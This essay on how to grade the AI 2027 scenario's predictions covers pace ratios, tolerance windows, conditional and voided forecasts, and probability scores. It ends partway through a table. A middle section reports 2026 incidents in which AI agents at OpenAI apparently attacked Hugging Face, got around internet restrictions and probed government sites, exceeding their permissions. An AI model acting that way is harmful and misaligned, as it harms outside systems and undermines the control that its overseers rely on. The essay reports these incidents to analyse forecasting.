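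Averages can conceal such errors. If one event has a pace of 1.75 and another 0.25, the mean is exactly 1, and the forecaster seems to have been on schedule although neither event was. The cause is that the multiplier is a ratio, so 2 and 0.5 are equally large errors but lie at different distances from 1. A grader can take logarithms, which puts them at equal distances. The geometric mean of 1.75 and 0.25 is 0.66, a sensible figure for overall speed. For accuracy, the grader should ignore the direction of each error before averaging:

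typical error = exp(average of |ln pace|).

By this calculation, the forecaster was typically wrong by a factor of 2.6. A scenario can have a pace near 1 but a large typical error, or a pace far from 1 but a small typical error. The second is easier to correct because a single adjustment fixes all the dates.

The order of events matters as well as their timing. The person who tracks the scenario noted in the same discussion that security problems and government involvement seemed to come before some of the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The scenario's explanations can still be right if everything happens uniformly more slowly than predicted, but if an effect comes before its supposed cause, the explanation was probably wrong, whatever the average pace.

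The same arithmetic applies to people who expect little from AI. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast in the 2025 survey was 62%, and the result was 82%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

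A prediction's pace is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait. Suppose a sceptic said in 2025 that a milestone was ten years away, and it arrives after two and a half. The pace is 4, so the sceptic was wrong by a factor of four. A company leader whose six-month promise took 18 months has a pace of 0.33 and was wrong by a factor of three. In everyday argument the company leader gets more ridicule, perhaps because people notice a broken promise on the date it was due.

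### Tolerance windows and misplaced storms

A simpler way to allow for bad timing is to give full credit if the event falls within a fixed window, such as three months either side of the predicted date. Anyone can apply this rule, but it treats a three-month error the same whether the forecast looked four months or ten years ahead. At the edge of the window, a single day also makes the difference between full credit and none.

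A window proportional to how far ahead the event was predicted works better. A grader could call an event on time if its pace, the predicted wait divided by the actual wait, is between 0.8 and 1.25. This allows a delay of one month for an event predicted four months ahead, about five months for one predicted 21 months ahead, and two and a half years for one predicted ten years ahead. When Armstrong gave Kurzweil's ten-year predictions two extra years to come true, he was in effect accepting a pace of 0.83.

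Meteorologists have long faced a similar problem. Suppose a forecast puts a storm over one town, and the storm hits the next town instead. A grader who checks each town separately counts two errors, one for the storm that did not come and one for the storm the forecast missed. A rival forecast with no storm at all gets only one error. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and it rewards forecasters for leaving storms out.

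It occurs with dates too. Suppose a grader asks about each month separately, and a scenario has an event in August that happens in September. The scenario is wrong about August and wrong about September. A sceptic who thought the event would never happen is right about August and wrong only about September, and so gets the better grade. Asking whether the event has happened *by* the end of each month removes the problem. The scenario is then wrong about August and right from September onwards, while the sceptic is wrong in every month after the event. (Forecasts that spread their probability over many dates need another kind of score.)

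Weather services also use neighbourhood methods, which compare what the forecast and the observations contain within an area around each point instead of at the point itself. One of these, the fractions skill score, takes the share of each neighbourhood that has rain in the forecast and the share that really had rain, and measures how well the shares match. Applied to a single event on a calendar, it reduces to

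score = 1 − delay / window,

with a minimum of zero. An early arrival counts like a delay of the same length.

| Forecast | Exact month | 3-month window | 13-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month off | 0 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Six months off | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Eleven months off | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Event never happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score falls gradually, and a forecast that misplaces an event never does worse than one that omits it. The score depends heavily on the size of the window, so meteorologists calculate it for several sizes and look for the smallest at which the forecast becomes useful. A scenario grader can do the same. The prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, which was off by 10–12 months because the result came late, is nearly useless to someone who had to plan by the quarter, but reasonably useful to someone who wanted to know whether it would take one year or five.

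None of these windows suits events that happen repeatedly. If AI companies suffer a notable security breach every few months, a prediction of one in March 2027 with three months' tolerance on either side is almost certain to come true. A grader should check how often such events occur before allowing any tolerance.

### When "late" becomes "wrong"

Read literally, a prediction with a deadline becomes false when the deadline passes, and a bet on it would settle that day. The pace multiplier supplements that verdict, but without a limit it can become an excuse, because any progress gives a pace above zero. A scenario that unfolds at a tenth of the predicted speed could still pass as "on track, just slower". The method includes a check for events that go in a different direction, but it has no numerical threshold for when progress is too slow.

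Forecasts can be expected to run somewhat late even when forecasters make no mistakes. Several commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* explained that a story that gives each step its most likely duration will probably run late as a whole, because a step can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Suppose a story has five steps, each of which most likely takes four months but takes six on average because some steps overrun badly. The story lasts 20 months, but the expected time is 30, which gives a pace of 0.67 even though nobody misjudged any step. Lifland replied that the team had not built the scenario quite so mechanically, and that the scenario's date for the superhuman coder was close to the most likely year for most of the authors. Still, a pace of 0.65 in the first year is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it appears.

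Until a predicted event happens, its pace has an upper limit that falls with time. In the story, the automated coder arrives 21 months after publication. If none exists by January 2028, 33 months after publication, the pace on that item is below 21/33, or 0.64. The limit falls to 0.47 by January 2029 and 0.37 by January 2030. A grader can publish this limit every year, which is more informative than marking the item "pending" or "behind".

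A natural way to set the cutoff is to compare the prediction with a rival's. Suppose a sceptic in April 2025 expected an automated coder in ten years. If it arrived after 42 months, it would have taken twice the story's 21 months, but only about a third of the sceptic's 120. Measured by ratio, the two dates are equally wrong at the square root of 21 × 120, which is about 50 months, or June 2029. If the coder arrives before then, the story's date was the better of the two. Kurzweil defended his bet on the Turing test in much the same way. This comparison works only if the sceptic named a date, and many do not.

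Some events don't build up gradually. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, and by August the authors judged that this had not happened. Benchmark scores and revenue grow over time, so slow progress still gives some reason to expect that they will reach the predicted level later. A decision to merge companies can't be 65% complete. The government may make it next month or never, so stretching the calendar to predict a merger in early 2027 would be guesswork. For such events, a grader should set a tolerance in advance, perhaps six months here, and mark the prediction wrong if the event hasn't happened by then.

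The tolerance should be even shorter if other parts of the story depend on the date. Chinese spies steal a model's weights in early 2027, while OpenBrain's lead still matters. A theft in 2029, after several rivals had built equally good models, would still match the prediction's wording, with a pace of about 0.5, but it would not have the same effect as the theft in the story.

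## How should a prediction be graded when its condition is not met?

In *AI 2027*, the theft of OpenBrain's model brings China within a few months of the lead, and a committee later considers China's progress when it votes on whether to slow down. If no theft happens, the prediction of a theft is wrong. But *AI 2027* does not predict what the committee would face without the theft, so a grader has to decide whether the predictions about later events still count.

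A prediction's condition can be stated in the text ("if the company slows down") or assumed without being stated ("if nobody intervenes"). It can also be inherited from earlier events, because each part of the story builds on the last.

### Stated conditions and the two endings

The endings of *AI 2027* are explicitly conditional on the committee's vote. If a real company slows down at that point, the race ending is void, including its prediction of deaths in 2030, and if the company continues, the slowdown ending is void. Predictions common to both endings can be graded whatever the committee decides. Lifland told Filan, for example, that the United States and China make a very similar deal in both, so a grader can score that deal if events get that far.

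The slowdown ending also assumes success, since the team wrote it to work out what success would look like. They had tried to write a safer version, in which things go well even if a two- or three-month pause isn't enough to make the AIs trustworthy, but they couldn't come up with international politics that seemed realistic. In the published version, the company has only a few months to spare and nobody can be confident that its fixes worked.

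If a real company slows down for three months and disaster follows, the ending isn't a failed prediction, because the authors never said that such a slowdown would probably work. For the same reason, they shouldn't get credit for predicting survival if the slowdown does work.

### Inherited conditions

If one failed step voids every step after it, a story can never have more than one miss, however wrong it is. In a story of 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of coming true, a grader would score only about nine steps on average.

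A narrower rule is to void a prediction only if it makes no sense without the event that didn't happen. If there is no theft, "The theft makes the race closer" is void. The prediction about the committee's vote can still be graded, because China could catch up in other ways and a company could face the same choice with a different rival. The story's prediction that an employee quits and leaks a memo about the AI's warning signs to the *New York Times* can be graded too, because it doesn't depend on the theft.

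A grader shouldn't void AI 2027's most likely year for the superhuman coder just because an earlier step in the scenario went differently. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, Lifland explained that this year depended only on the starting point in 2025, while for other choices one might take all the earlier events as given.

In the same discussion, Lifland added a much larger condition by calling the story's trajectory "our best guess conditional on the AGI timelines depicted". The team was describing what 2025 and 2026 would look like if AGI were going to arrive as early as it does in the story, which was earlier than their median forecasts. If AGI comes late, a strict reading of this condition would void the whole scenario, including predictions for 2025 that have already come true. Nobody grades this way, and Lifland thought it was useful to compare the scenario with real events.

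It seems best to grade these predictions when their dates arrive. A prediction may miss because the forecasters misjudged what a fast path looks like, or because they described it well but the world isn't on it. Either kind of miss counts against the scenario, but only the first counts against the forecasters' skill at working out what would follow from early AGI.

### Unstated conditions

Readers of a scenario usually assume that no pandemic or major war interrupts it. Scenario authors sometimes state these assumptions in a separate document. In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on the superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) assume no large catastrophe, no "government or self-imposed slowdown" and no serious supply chain disruption. A grader can accept these conditions for the forecasts in that supplement, though someone who read only the scenario would not know about them.

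Graders shouldn't void a prediction over a condition that its authors never wrote down. The authors could have included it, and almost any miss involves some surprising event that a forecaster could later call an exception.

An assumption can also be a prediction. The AI 2027 website describes a role-playing exercise that starts in the scenario's April 2027, the last period its authors thought was close to a robust prediction. One reason they gave was that major government intervention was unlikely before somebody built an automated research engineer. If a government intervenes earlier, that claim is a miss, even if the intervention voids other predictions.

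### A bet that both sides call off

The standard treatment of a failed condition comes from betting. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained conditional probability through bets that both sides call off if the condition fails. Someone who bets on a horse "if the track is dry" gets the stake back if it rains. The bet can be won, lost or void.

Metaculus has the same rule for its conditional questions. Forecasters give one probability for an event if the condition holds and another if it doesn't. Once the condition resolves, the site annuls the branch that didn't happen.

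In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. This rule works badly for grading predictions, because a grader who followed it would have to mark both "if the Moon explodes, AI progress will stop" and "if the Moon explodes, AI progress will double" as correct.

Voiding also keeps the Brier score's incentive for forecasters to report their real probabilities, because it only multiplies the expected score by the chance that the condition holds.

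The same multiplication shows the drawback of voiding predictions whose conditions are not met. If a condition has no chance of being met, the expected score is zero whatever the forecaster reports, so someone whose conditions never hold is never tested. A scenario writer could forecast each year what would happen if the government nationalised the AI companies. A sceptic could predict that progress would stop if companies did nothing except build larger models, which could never be marked wrong because they always try other things too. A scorecard should include the number of voided predictions, since three hits and 40 voids is not an impressive record.

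### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38.

A slowdown then comes, and the milestone doesn't.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone, if no slowdown | 50% | There was a slowdown | Void |
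| Milestone, if slowdown | 10% | No milestone | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Slowdown | 30% | Slowdown | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| Milestone, overall | 38% | No milestone | 0.38² = 0.144 |

The forecaster was right about what a slowdown would do but thought one fairly unlikely, so the large error is about politics. The overall score of 0.144 looks good, so this error is easy to miss. The overall forecast can be calculated from the other three, so adding up all four scores counts the same judgements twice.

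If the forecaster had published only the 50%, there would be nothing to score. Anyone who attaches a condition to a forecast should therefore also give a probability for the condition.

Suppose a sceptic in the same example gives the milestone a 20% chance without a slowdown, a 5% chance with one, and the same 30% chance of a slowdown. The sceptic's overall probability is 15.5%, for a score of 0.024, which is much better than the other forecaster's 0.144. But the two disagreed mainly about whether the technology would be ready without a slowdown, and the slowdown stopped anyone from finding out. The sceptic forecast the outcome better but has learned little about that disagreement.

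### The change of August 2026

*AI 2027* didn't make clear whether it was forecasting when AI milestones would actually appear, or when they would appear if development went as fast as was technically feasible, for example without government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes. In August 2026 its forecasters admitted that they had been unclear. They hadn't thought much about the question, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns.

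They decided that from then on they would forecast the fastest technically feasible course, and they edited the supplementary materials to match. They considered this more informative than trying to account for how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

I think a forecast that assumes no slowdown is useful to some readers. An official considering a slowdown needs to know what would happen without one, and a forecast that already includes the official's decision is of little help. Forecasters who know about AI research also aren't necessarily good at predicting what governments will do. But an employee planning a career, or a reader checking whether the story is coming true, needs a forecast of what will actually happen, and that has to include the probability of a slowdown.

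One objection is that a condition added later can excuse a wrong prediction. If no automated coder exists by the predicted date, the authors can now cite a slowdown, but under the old wording they would have been wrong. The suspicion is natural because OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training in the same month as the change.

The evidence that they changed what they were forecasting to protect themselves is weak, though. In the April 2025 supplement, the model and main chart already assumed no slowdown, while a separate "all-things-considered" forecast adjusted for outside influences such as geopolitics and the economy. That adjustment moved Lifland's median from 2028 to 2030. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he attributed the extra time mostly to a general suspicion that the model was missing something. In the same paper, he moved the new model's median from late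 2030 to mid-2032, again mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and also for possible shortages of training data. If slowdowns contributed little to the old dates, removing them changes the forecast very little.

A forecast from before August 2026 should be graded on the wording it had when people read it. The all-things-considered dates of April 2025 therefore remain forecasts of the actual world, and a slowdown can't void them. The model's dates are conditional on no slowdown, and the forum version, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, includes the same condition. Because some of the documents have been edited, a grader should check the wording of both sets of dates against copies saved before August 2026.

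Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement is a good model for such edits. It has dated notes even for small corrections, including a change to a 90th percentile four days after publication. On 25 August 2026 it had no note from that month, so the authors probably edited other documents, but an unmarked edit to the supplement is possible.

### Can anyone check "as fast as technically feasible"?

Read literally, the new condition will never hold, because companies spend computing power on consumer products instead of research, and they wait for permits and lawyers. If each of these counts as making development slower than it could have been, the forecast can never fail. The intended condition is presumably narrower, since the example given is a government stepping in, but a grader needs it in writing. It could be that no government order or company decision stops most frontier training at the leading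 company for more than three months in total.

Even then, full speed is a hypothetical, and the worlds in which nobody slows down are not a fair sample for testing it. In an invented example, half of the possible worlds are fast, with a 90% chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. The other half are slow, with a 10% chance. The probability at full speed is 50%. But rapid progress causes alarming incidents, so the chance of a slowdown is 50% in the fast worlds and only 10% in the slow ones. Among the worlds without a slowdown, the milestone arrives in

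(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.27 / 0.7 ≈ 39%.

The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, as in the earlier example. A forecaster who correctly gives 50% for full speed will seem overconfident to a grader who scores only the worlds where no slowdown happened, because the slowdowns have removed many of the cases in which the forecaster would have been right. A forecaster should therefore say whether "without a slowdown" means "in worlds where none happens" or "if someone prevented one".

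### A forecast that counted the delays

FutureSearch took the opposite approach in April 2025. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) listed reasons for expecting the milestones much later, two of them non-technical. They doubted that many companies would give most of their resources to AI for internal use, since OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue. They also thought that a longer timeline would give governments more time to step in, and noted that the United States had announced large tariffs the day before the scenario came out. They thought the AI 2027 team had left out earlier government intervention for the sake of the narrative, though it might turn out to be the most important consideration.

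A slowdown in 2026 or 2027 would do little to vindicate FutureSearch, because most of the gap between its forecast and Lifland's had nothing to do with governments. FutureSearch used the AI Futures Project's method, as it explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, and got a median of January 2032. Including outside factors moved the median only to 2033. The difference from Lifland's 2028 came from the forecasters' differing estimates of how much progress would still be needed once AIs had mastered a benchmark of research tasks.

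| Remaining step | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 months | 18.3 months |
| Handling large codebases | 3 months | 11 months |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 months | 13.5 months |
| Unknown further steps | 5.5 months | 14.7 months |
| All seven steps in the model, added up | 42.5 months | 74.6 months |

These are median estimates by Lifland, Jurkovic and their FutureSearch colleagues, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Adding medians is crude, but it shows that the main disagreement was technical. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2032 after years of uninterrupted work, FutureSearch was right mostly for its technical reasons. If it arrives in 2032 because governments halted training for three years, FutureSearch got the date right, but most of its reasoning was not tested.

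In April 2026, a forecaster at FutureSearch still thought the commercial and government friction was real but wondered whether it would slow development much. The forecaster moved from 2032 to 2031, starting from the model's 2025 estimate, which left out such outside factors. A grader who wants to credit FutureSearch for counting government delays should therefore grade the 2033 figure.

### How much could the pauses of 2026 explain?

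The slowdown condition was no longer hypothetical after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It then paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

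A broader pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces this to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) connects it to incidents from the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it apparently had not resumed by early October.

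Each of these pauses is literally a "self-imposed slowdown", but if that were enough to void a forecast, two weeks of partial inactivity would void predictions that cover several years. It is fairer to estimate the longest delay the pauses could have caused and extend the deadline by that much.

A pause that stops a share *s* of progress for a time *t* delays progress by about *s* × *t*. The table assumes that OpenAI was the only company that mattered, which favours the authors in most respects but counts against them in one.

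 It leaves out Anthropic's partial pauses, but it also ignores the chance that a rival would keep working and reach the milestone first.

| Pause at OpenAI | Length | Delay if all progress stopped | Delay if half stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, if on hold from 20 July to 28 August | 39 days | 1.3 months | 0.6 months |
| September pause, if it lasts from 25 September to the end of 2026 | 97 days | 3.2 months | 1.6 months |
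| Both | 136 days | 4.5 months | 2.2 months |

The two-week pause isn't in the table because it probably fell within the first row. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). Shelving the release doesn't affect the superhuman coder forecast, because that forecast is about what the leading company develops internally.

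The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Adding the maximum of 4.5 months for pauses moves that date to roughly the end of July. If the coder arrives at the end of 2027, the pauses explain at most about half of the delay, and if it arrives at the end of 2028, about a fifth. They explain none of the roughly three-month lag behind the story that the authors measured at the end of 2025, because nobody had paused anything by then.

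A pause can delay progress by more than its own length if it has lasting effects. If new safeguards make all later work 10% slower, they add another 1.2 months of delay every year. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, working without AI tools for three months delays progress by about 1.2 months, which the table's column for a complete stop already covers.

A miss could have other explanations too. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasters who list the skills AIs still lack tend to discover more missing skills once AIs have acquired the first ones. Acquiring these extra skills could easily add more than 4.5 months, so anyone who defends the forecast by blaming the pauses has to show that it didn't.

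These pauses may also not count as non-technical. OpenAI stopped because its agents kept exceeding their permissions, and GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. A system that attacks other companies' servers hardly qualifies as an automated coder, because few companies would choose it over their human engineers. Brendan Halstead, who works on the forecasts with Kokotajlo and Lifland, suggested in August that alignment could itself become the bottleneck for the automated coder. If so, making the agents dependable is part of the technical work, and the time it takes shouldn't extend the deadline. I would extend the deadline only for the part of a pause that continued after the company had fixed the fault, or that a government imposed for other reasons. The extension could then be close to zero.

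### Warnings that change the outcome

Some forecasters hope their predictions will turn out to be wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that a public prediction can change the outcome it describes. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly in response, and their organisations helped stop it from coming true. Predictions like this later became known as self-defeating prophecies.

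A warning is usually a forecast that disaster will come if nobody acts, with the condition left unstated. When people act and no disaster comes, the conditional forecast is void. It counts as neither a success nor a failure, because nobody saw what would have happened without the action. If the warning had no such condition, it is a miss, and the forecaster has to argue for an exception.

Before the year 2000, engineers warned that old software would misread the date, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong. The repairs may have prevented a disaster, but some countries that had spent far less also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the warning was exaggerated. The comparison isn't perfect, since those countries also used software that others had repaired, but it is much better evidence about the warning's accuracy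 than the absence of disaster alone.

A defender of an AI scenario would first have to show that its warning influenced the people who acted. Records from the time that mention the scenario, such as minutes or messages, would be good evidence, and stronger than an executive's later recollection. The pauses of 2026 do poorly on this test so far, because the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents gave the company sufficient reason to pause. It might have done the same if nobody had written *AI 2027*, although the scenario could have helped some staff recognise the danger sooner.

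The action also has to be large enough and early enough to account for the miss. Even if *AI 2027* had caused every pause at OpenAI, those pauses would explain only the delay in the table, and a superhuman coder that is three years late would need another explanation. The case that action caused the miss is stronger if the warning signs appeared on schedule until people acted, then stopped appearing. It is stronger still if the forecaster published separate probabilities beforehand for outcomes with and without action, as in the worked example.

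The same standard applies to reassuring predictions. Suppose a sceptic says that AI agents pose no security risk, companies relax their precautions, and agents break into a hospital. The prediction is still a miss, even if the companies should have been more careful. If a scenario about a race between the United States and China persuades both governments to race, it has helped to make its own prediction come true. A grader should still mark the prediction correct, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasters understood where events were heading before they published the scenario.

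## Should graders score the story or the authors' stated probabilities?

Most of *AI 2027*'s authors expected its events to take longer than they do in the story, and they published their own dates alongside it. If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, a grader will record a large miss for the story but may find little wrong with the authors' dates.

### What the authors believed in April 2025

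In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo wrote that his median for AGI was "now in 2028", up from 2027, where it had been since 2022. The AI Futures Project quotes this in its history of the team's forecasts. His chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was therefore below 50%, but it could have been 40% or 30%. A grader who wants to score him on 2027 needs a percentage that he wrote down at the time, because any figure worked out from the median is the grader's own guess. The project guesses in the other direction, from a probability to a median, when it tentatively turns the 30% chance by 2040 that Kokotajlo gave in 2018 into a median of 2070.

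Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, which he got by adding a year to his 2030 median for the superhuman coder. The supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic gives each forecaster's 80% range for the superhuman coder, which leaves a 10% chance on either side.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2026 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Lifland | 2026 | 2030 | After 2050 |
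| FutureSearch (three forecasters combined) | 2027 | 2033 | After 2050 |

These ranges are very wide. Lifland thought there was about a one in ten chance that the coder would exist by 2026 and at least a one in ten chance that it still wouldn't exist in 2050, and a single story can't depict both outcomes. The forecasters also disagreed less than their medians suggest about whether 2027 was possible. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* defends FutureSearch's much later dates but still calls 2027 "conceivable".

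The team has described 2027 as its most likely year in several ways. The April supplement calls it "one of the most likely years" for the coder in the model-based forecasts. That autumn, in the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027*, Lifland recalled that most of the authors' modes were around 2027–2028. The team was firmer in a paragraph it added to the scenario's foreword on 22 November 2025, writing that "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication" and that their medians were somewhat later. That paragraph is about AGI, while the other two statements are about the coder, which comes earlier in the story. A grader should probably rely on the supplement, because it was public in April 2025.

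In *AI 2027*, AIs take a year to go from capable research engineer to surpassing all humans. *AI 2027* calls this pace "roughly our median guess" and adds that it could plausibly be about five times faster or slower, which gives a range of ten weeks to five years. The AIs in the story also come to want things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, for their own sake. Lifland, speaking to Filan from memory, gave that detail only a 10% or 20% chance. A likeliest year, a median duration and an unlikely detail therefore all appear in the same confident prose, and a reader can't tell them apart without the supplements.

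Alexander came closest to giving the whole story a probability. In his launch post at Astral Codex Ten, he suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

### Why the story stayed in 2027

Kokotajlo led the project, and the story followed his dates from the start. When the team began drafting in early 2024, his median was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's to 2031, but changing the story's date by then would have meant rewriting much of it.

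A reader could fairly ask why a team with medians of 2028 and 2031 didn't compromise on 2029 or 2030. Keeping 2027 saved the team work, but that is no reason to believe in the date. A better defence is that authors can reasonably depict the year they think most likely if they say so, and that people should prepare for an early arrival even if its chance is well below half.

The best year to put in a scenario's title also depends on how people will grade it. A forecaster does best by naming the mode if the grader only checks whether the year is exactly right, but by naming the median if the grader measures how far off it was, because the median minimizes the average error.

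### A story made of likeliest steps

The two answers can differ greatly. Suppose a scenario has three steps whose durations are independent, and each step has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 and a 20% chance of taking 30. If the author chooses the most likely duration for every step, the story lasts 18 months and has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Three different sequences last 24 months, because the one slower step can come first, second or last. Together they have a probability of

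3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 22.5%,

which makes 24 months the likeliest total. The chance of finishing within 30 months is 48.5%, and within 36 months it is 51.2%, so the median is 36.

| Forecast | Chance of being exactly right | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months, from the likeliest steps | 12.5% | 19.8 months |
| 24 months, the likeliest total | 22.5% | 15.3 months |
| 36 months, the median | 2.7% | 13.3 months |

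The median is rarely exactly right, but it has the smallest average error. The 18-month story is the most likely sequence, but it is also the fastest possible one, so events can't happen sooner than it predicts. If the three steps take 36 months, its pace is 0.5, even though the author correctly named the most likely duration of each step.

If the steps affect one another, an author who picks the most likely option at each step can miss the most likely story. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of helping the AI companies and a 40% chance of restraining them. If it helps them, one of two equally likely outcomes follows, so each of those stories has a 30% chance. If it restrains them, one outcome has a 90% chance, so that story has a 36% chance. An author working step by step would have the government help the companies and so miss the 36% story.

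A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a more extreme example. Suppose a computer draws an image by making each pixel black with a 51% chance and white with a 49% chance. The most likely image is completely black, but nearly every image it draws is about half white. The commenter's remedy, which comes from physics, is to choose a summary that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by a certain date, and forecast its most likely value. A grader can use the same kind of summary to check whether a scenario had about the right number of breakthroughs, security failures or government interventions, even if the authors picked the wrong ones.

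Lifland gave much the same reason for not always choosing the most likely event, and in those comments he gave an example from writing the scenario. If the team had gone through possible algorithmic improvements month by month, it might never have included any, since no particular improvement was likely in any particular month. But the team thought some improvements would probably come before the superhuman coder, so it chose two of the most likely and put them just before that point. One lets a model pass its internal state forward as numbers instead of words, and the other gives many copies of a model a shared memory. If real companies develop a superhuman coder through two other improvements, a grader should mark these details wrong but the broader expectation right.

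The result also depends on how finely the authors divide the possibilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AIs end up with the goals people intended, and a 10% chance of each of seven kinds of misalignment. The intended goals are then the most likely of the eight outcomes, even though misalignment as a whole has a 70% chance. Lifland said the team first chose between intended goals and misalignment, then picked one of the most likely specific goals.

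In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) sorts those goals into six groups, from obeying the developers' written rules to seeking reward, and notes that an AI might combine several. He explains that the team had to choose something specific for the story. Suppose the team gave the chosen goal a 15% probability, in the middle of the range Lifland remembers.

| What AIs turn out to want | Grade for the story | Brier score for the 15% |
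|---|---|---|
| Something else | Wrong | 0.15² = 0.02 |
| The goal in the story | Right | 0.85² = 0.72 |

The two grades disagree in both rows. A scenario team that gets a detail right after rating it unlikely will want to advertise the hit, even though it had expected a miss. A grader who credits the team with such a hit should also count the misses among its other unlikely details.

### Why detail convinces readers

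The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that adding detail to an event can make it seem more likely, even though the added detail makes it less likely. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they had tested 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

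Every future that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can't be more likely. But the group that read about Poland averaged 0.47%, and the other group averaged 0.14% (geometric means, which reduce the influence of a few very high answers). Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, 85% of 142 students thought Linda, an invented woman with a history of political activism, was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

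The invasion probably raised the estimates because it gave people a reason why relations might collapse. A scenario gives such reasons throughout, so someone who has just finished *AI 2027* may find its events more likely than its authors did. If a grader feels that the story made a definite prediction, that feeling comes partly from this effect.

None of this shows that the authors made the mistake themselves, since Lifland has said that added detail makes a scenario less likely. Detail can also make sceptics' stories more convincing to readers. "Investors lose patience with one company's losses, its partners cancel their data centres and the AI boom ends" sounds better informed than "the AI boom ends", but it is less likely.

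### How to score a spread of dates

A median is only one point in a forecast, and a grader who uses it alone ignores how sure the forecaster was. The ranked probability score uses the whole spread. The grader chooses a series of cutoff dates, calculates a Brier score at each for the claim that the event has happened by then, and adds them up:

RPS = Σ (*F*ₖ − *O*ₖ)².

Here *F*ₖ is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by cutoff *k*, and *O*ₖ is 1 if it happened by then and 0 if it didn't. Because the probabilities are cumulative, a forecaster who expected the event a year too early gets a better score than one who was equally confident but five years too early.

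Suppose forecaster A expects a milestone fairly soon and forecaster B is a sceptic. The event happens in 2029.

| By the end of | A's probability | B's probability | Had it happened? | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 2% | No | 0.0400 | 0.0004 |
| 2027 | 40% | 5% | No | 0.1600 | 0.0025 |
| 2028 | 55% | 12% | No | 0.3025 | 0.0144 |
| 2029 | 65% | 20% | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.6400 |
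| Total | | | | 0.625 | 0.657 |

A scores slightly better than B. A's penalty is spread over several years in which the event did not happen, while nearly all of B's comes from 2029, the year it happened.

The yearly cutoffs are a convenience, and a grader could use months or days instead. With cutoffs at every instant, the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *O*(*t*))² d*t*.

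If time is measured in years, so is the score. A forecaster who names one date with complete certainty scores the number of years by which that date was wrong, so a single date can be compared with a spread of probabilities. If the story's date of March 2027 for a superhuman coder were treated as certain and the real one arrived in March 2030, the story would score 3. A forecaster who had spread the probability sensibly around 2030 would score much less.

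Applying the full score to the April 2025 forecasts takes some guesswork. The supplement's summary gives three points on each forecaster's distribution, and two of the three upper limits are "after 2050". A grader would have to draw a curve through those points and decide where its tail ends. Comparing only the medians is cruder, but nobody can adjust that comparison after the event.

| Superhuman coder arrives in | Story (2027) | Jurkovic (2028) | Lifland (2030) | FutureSearch (2033) |
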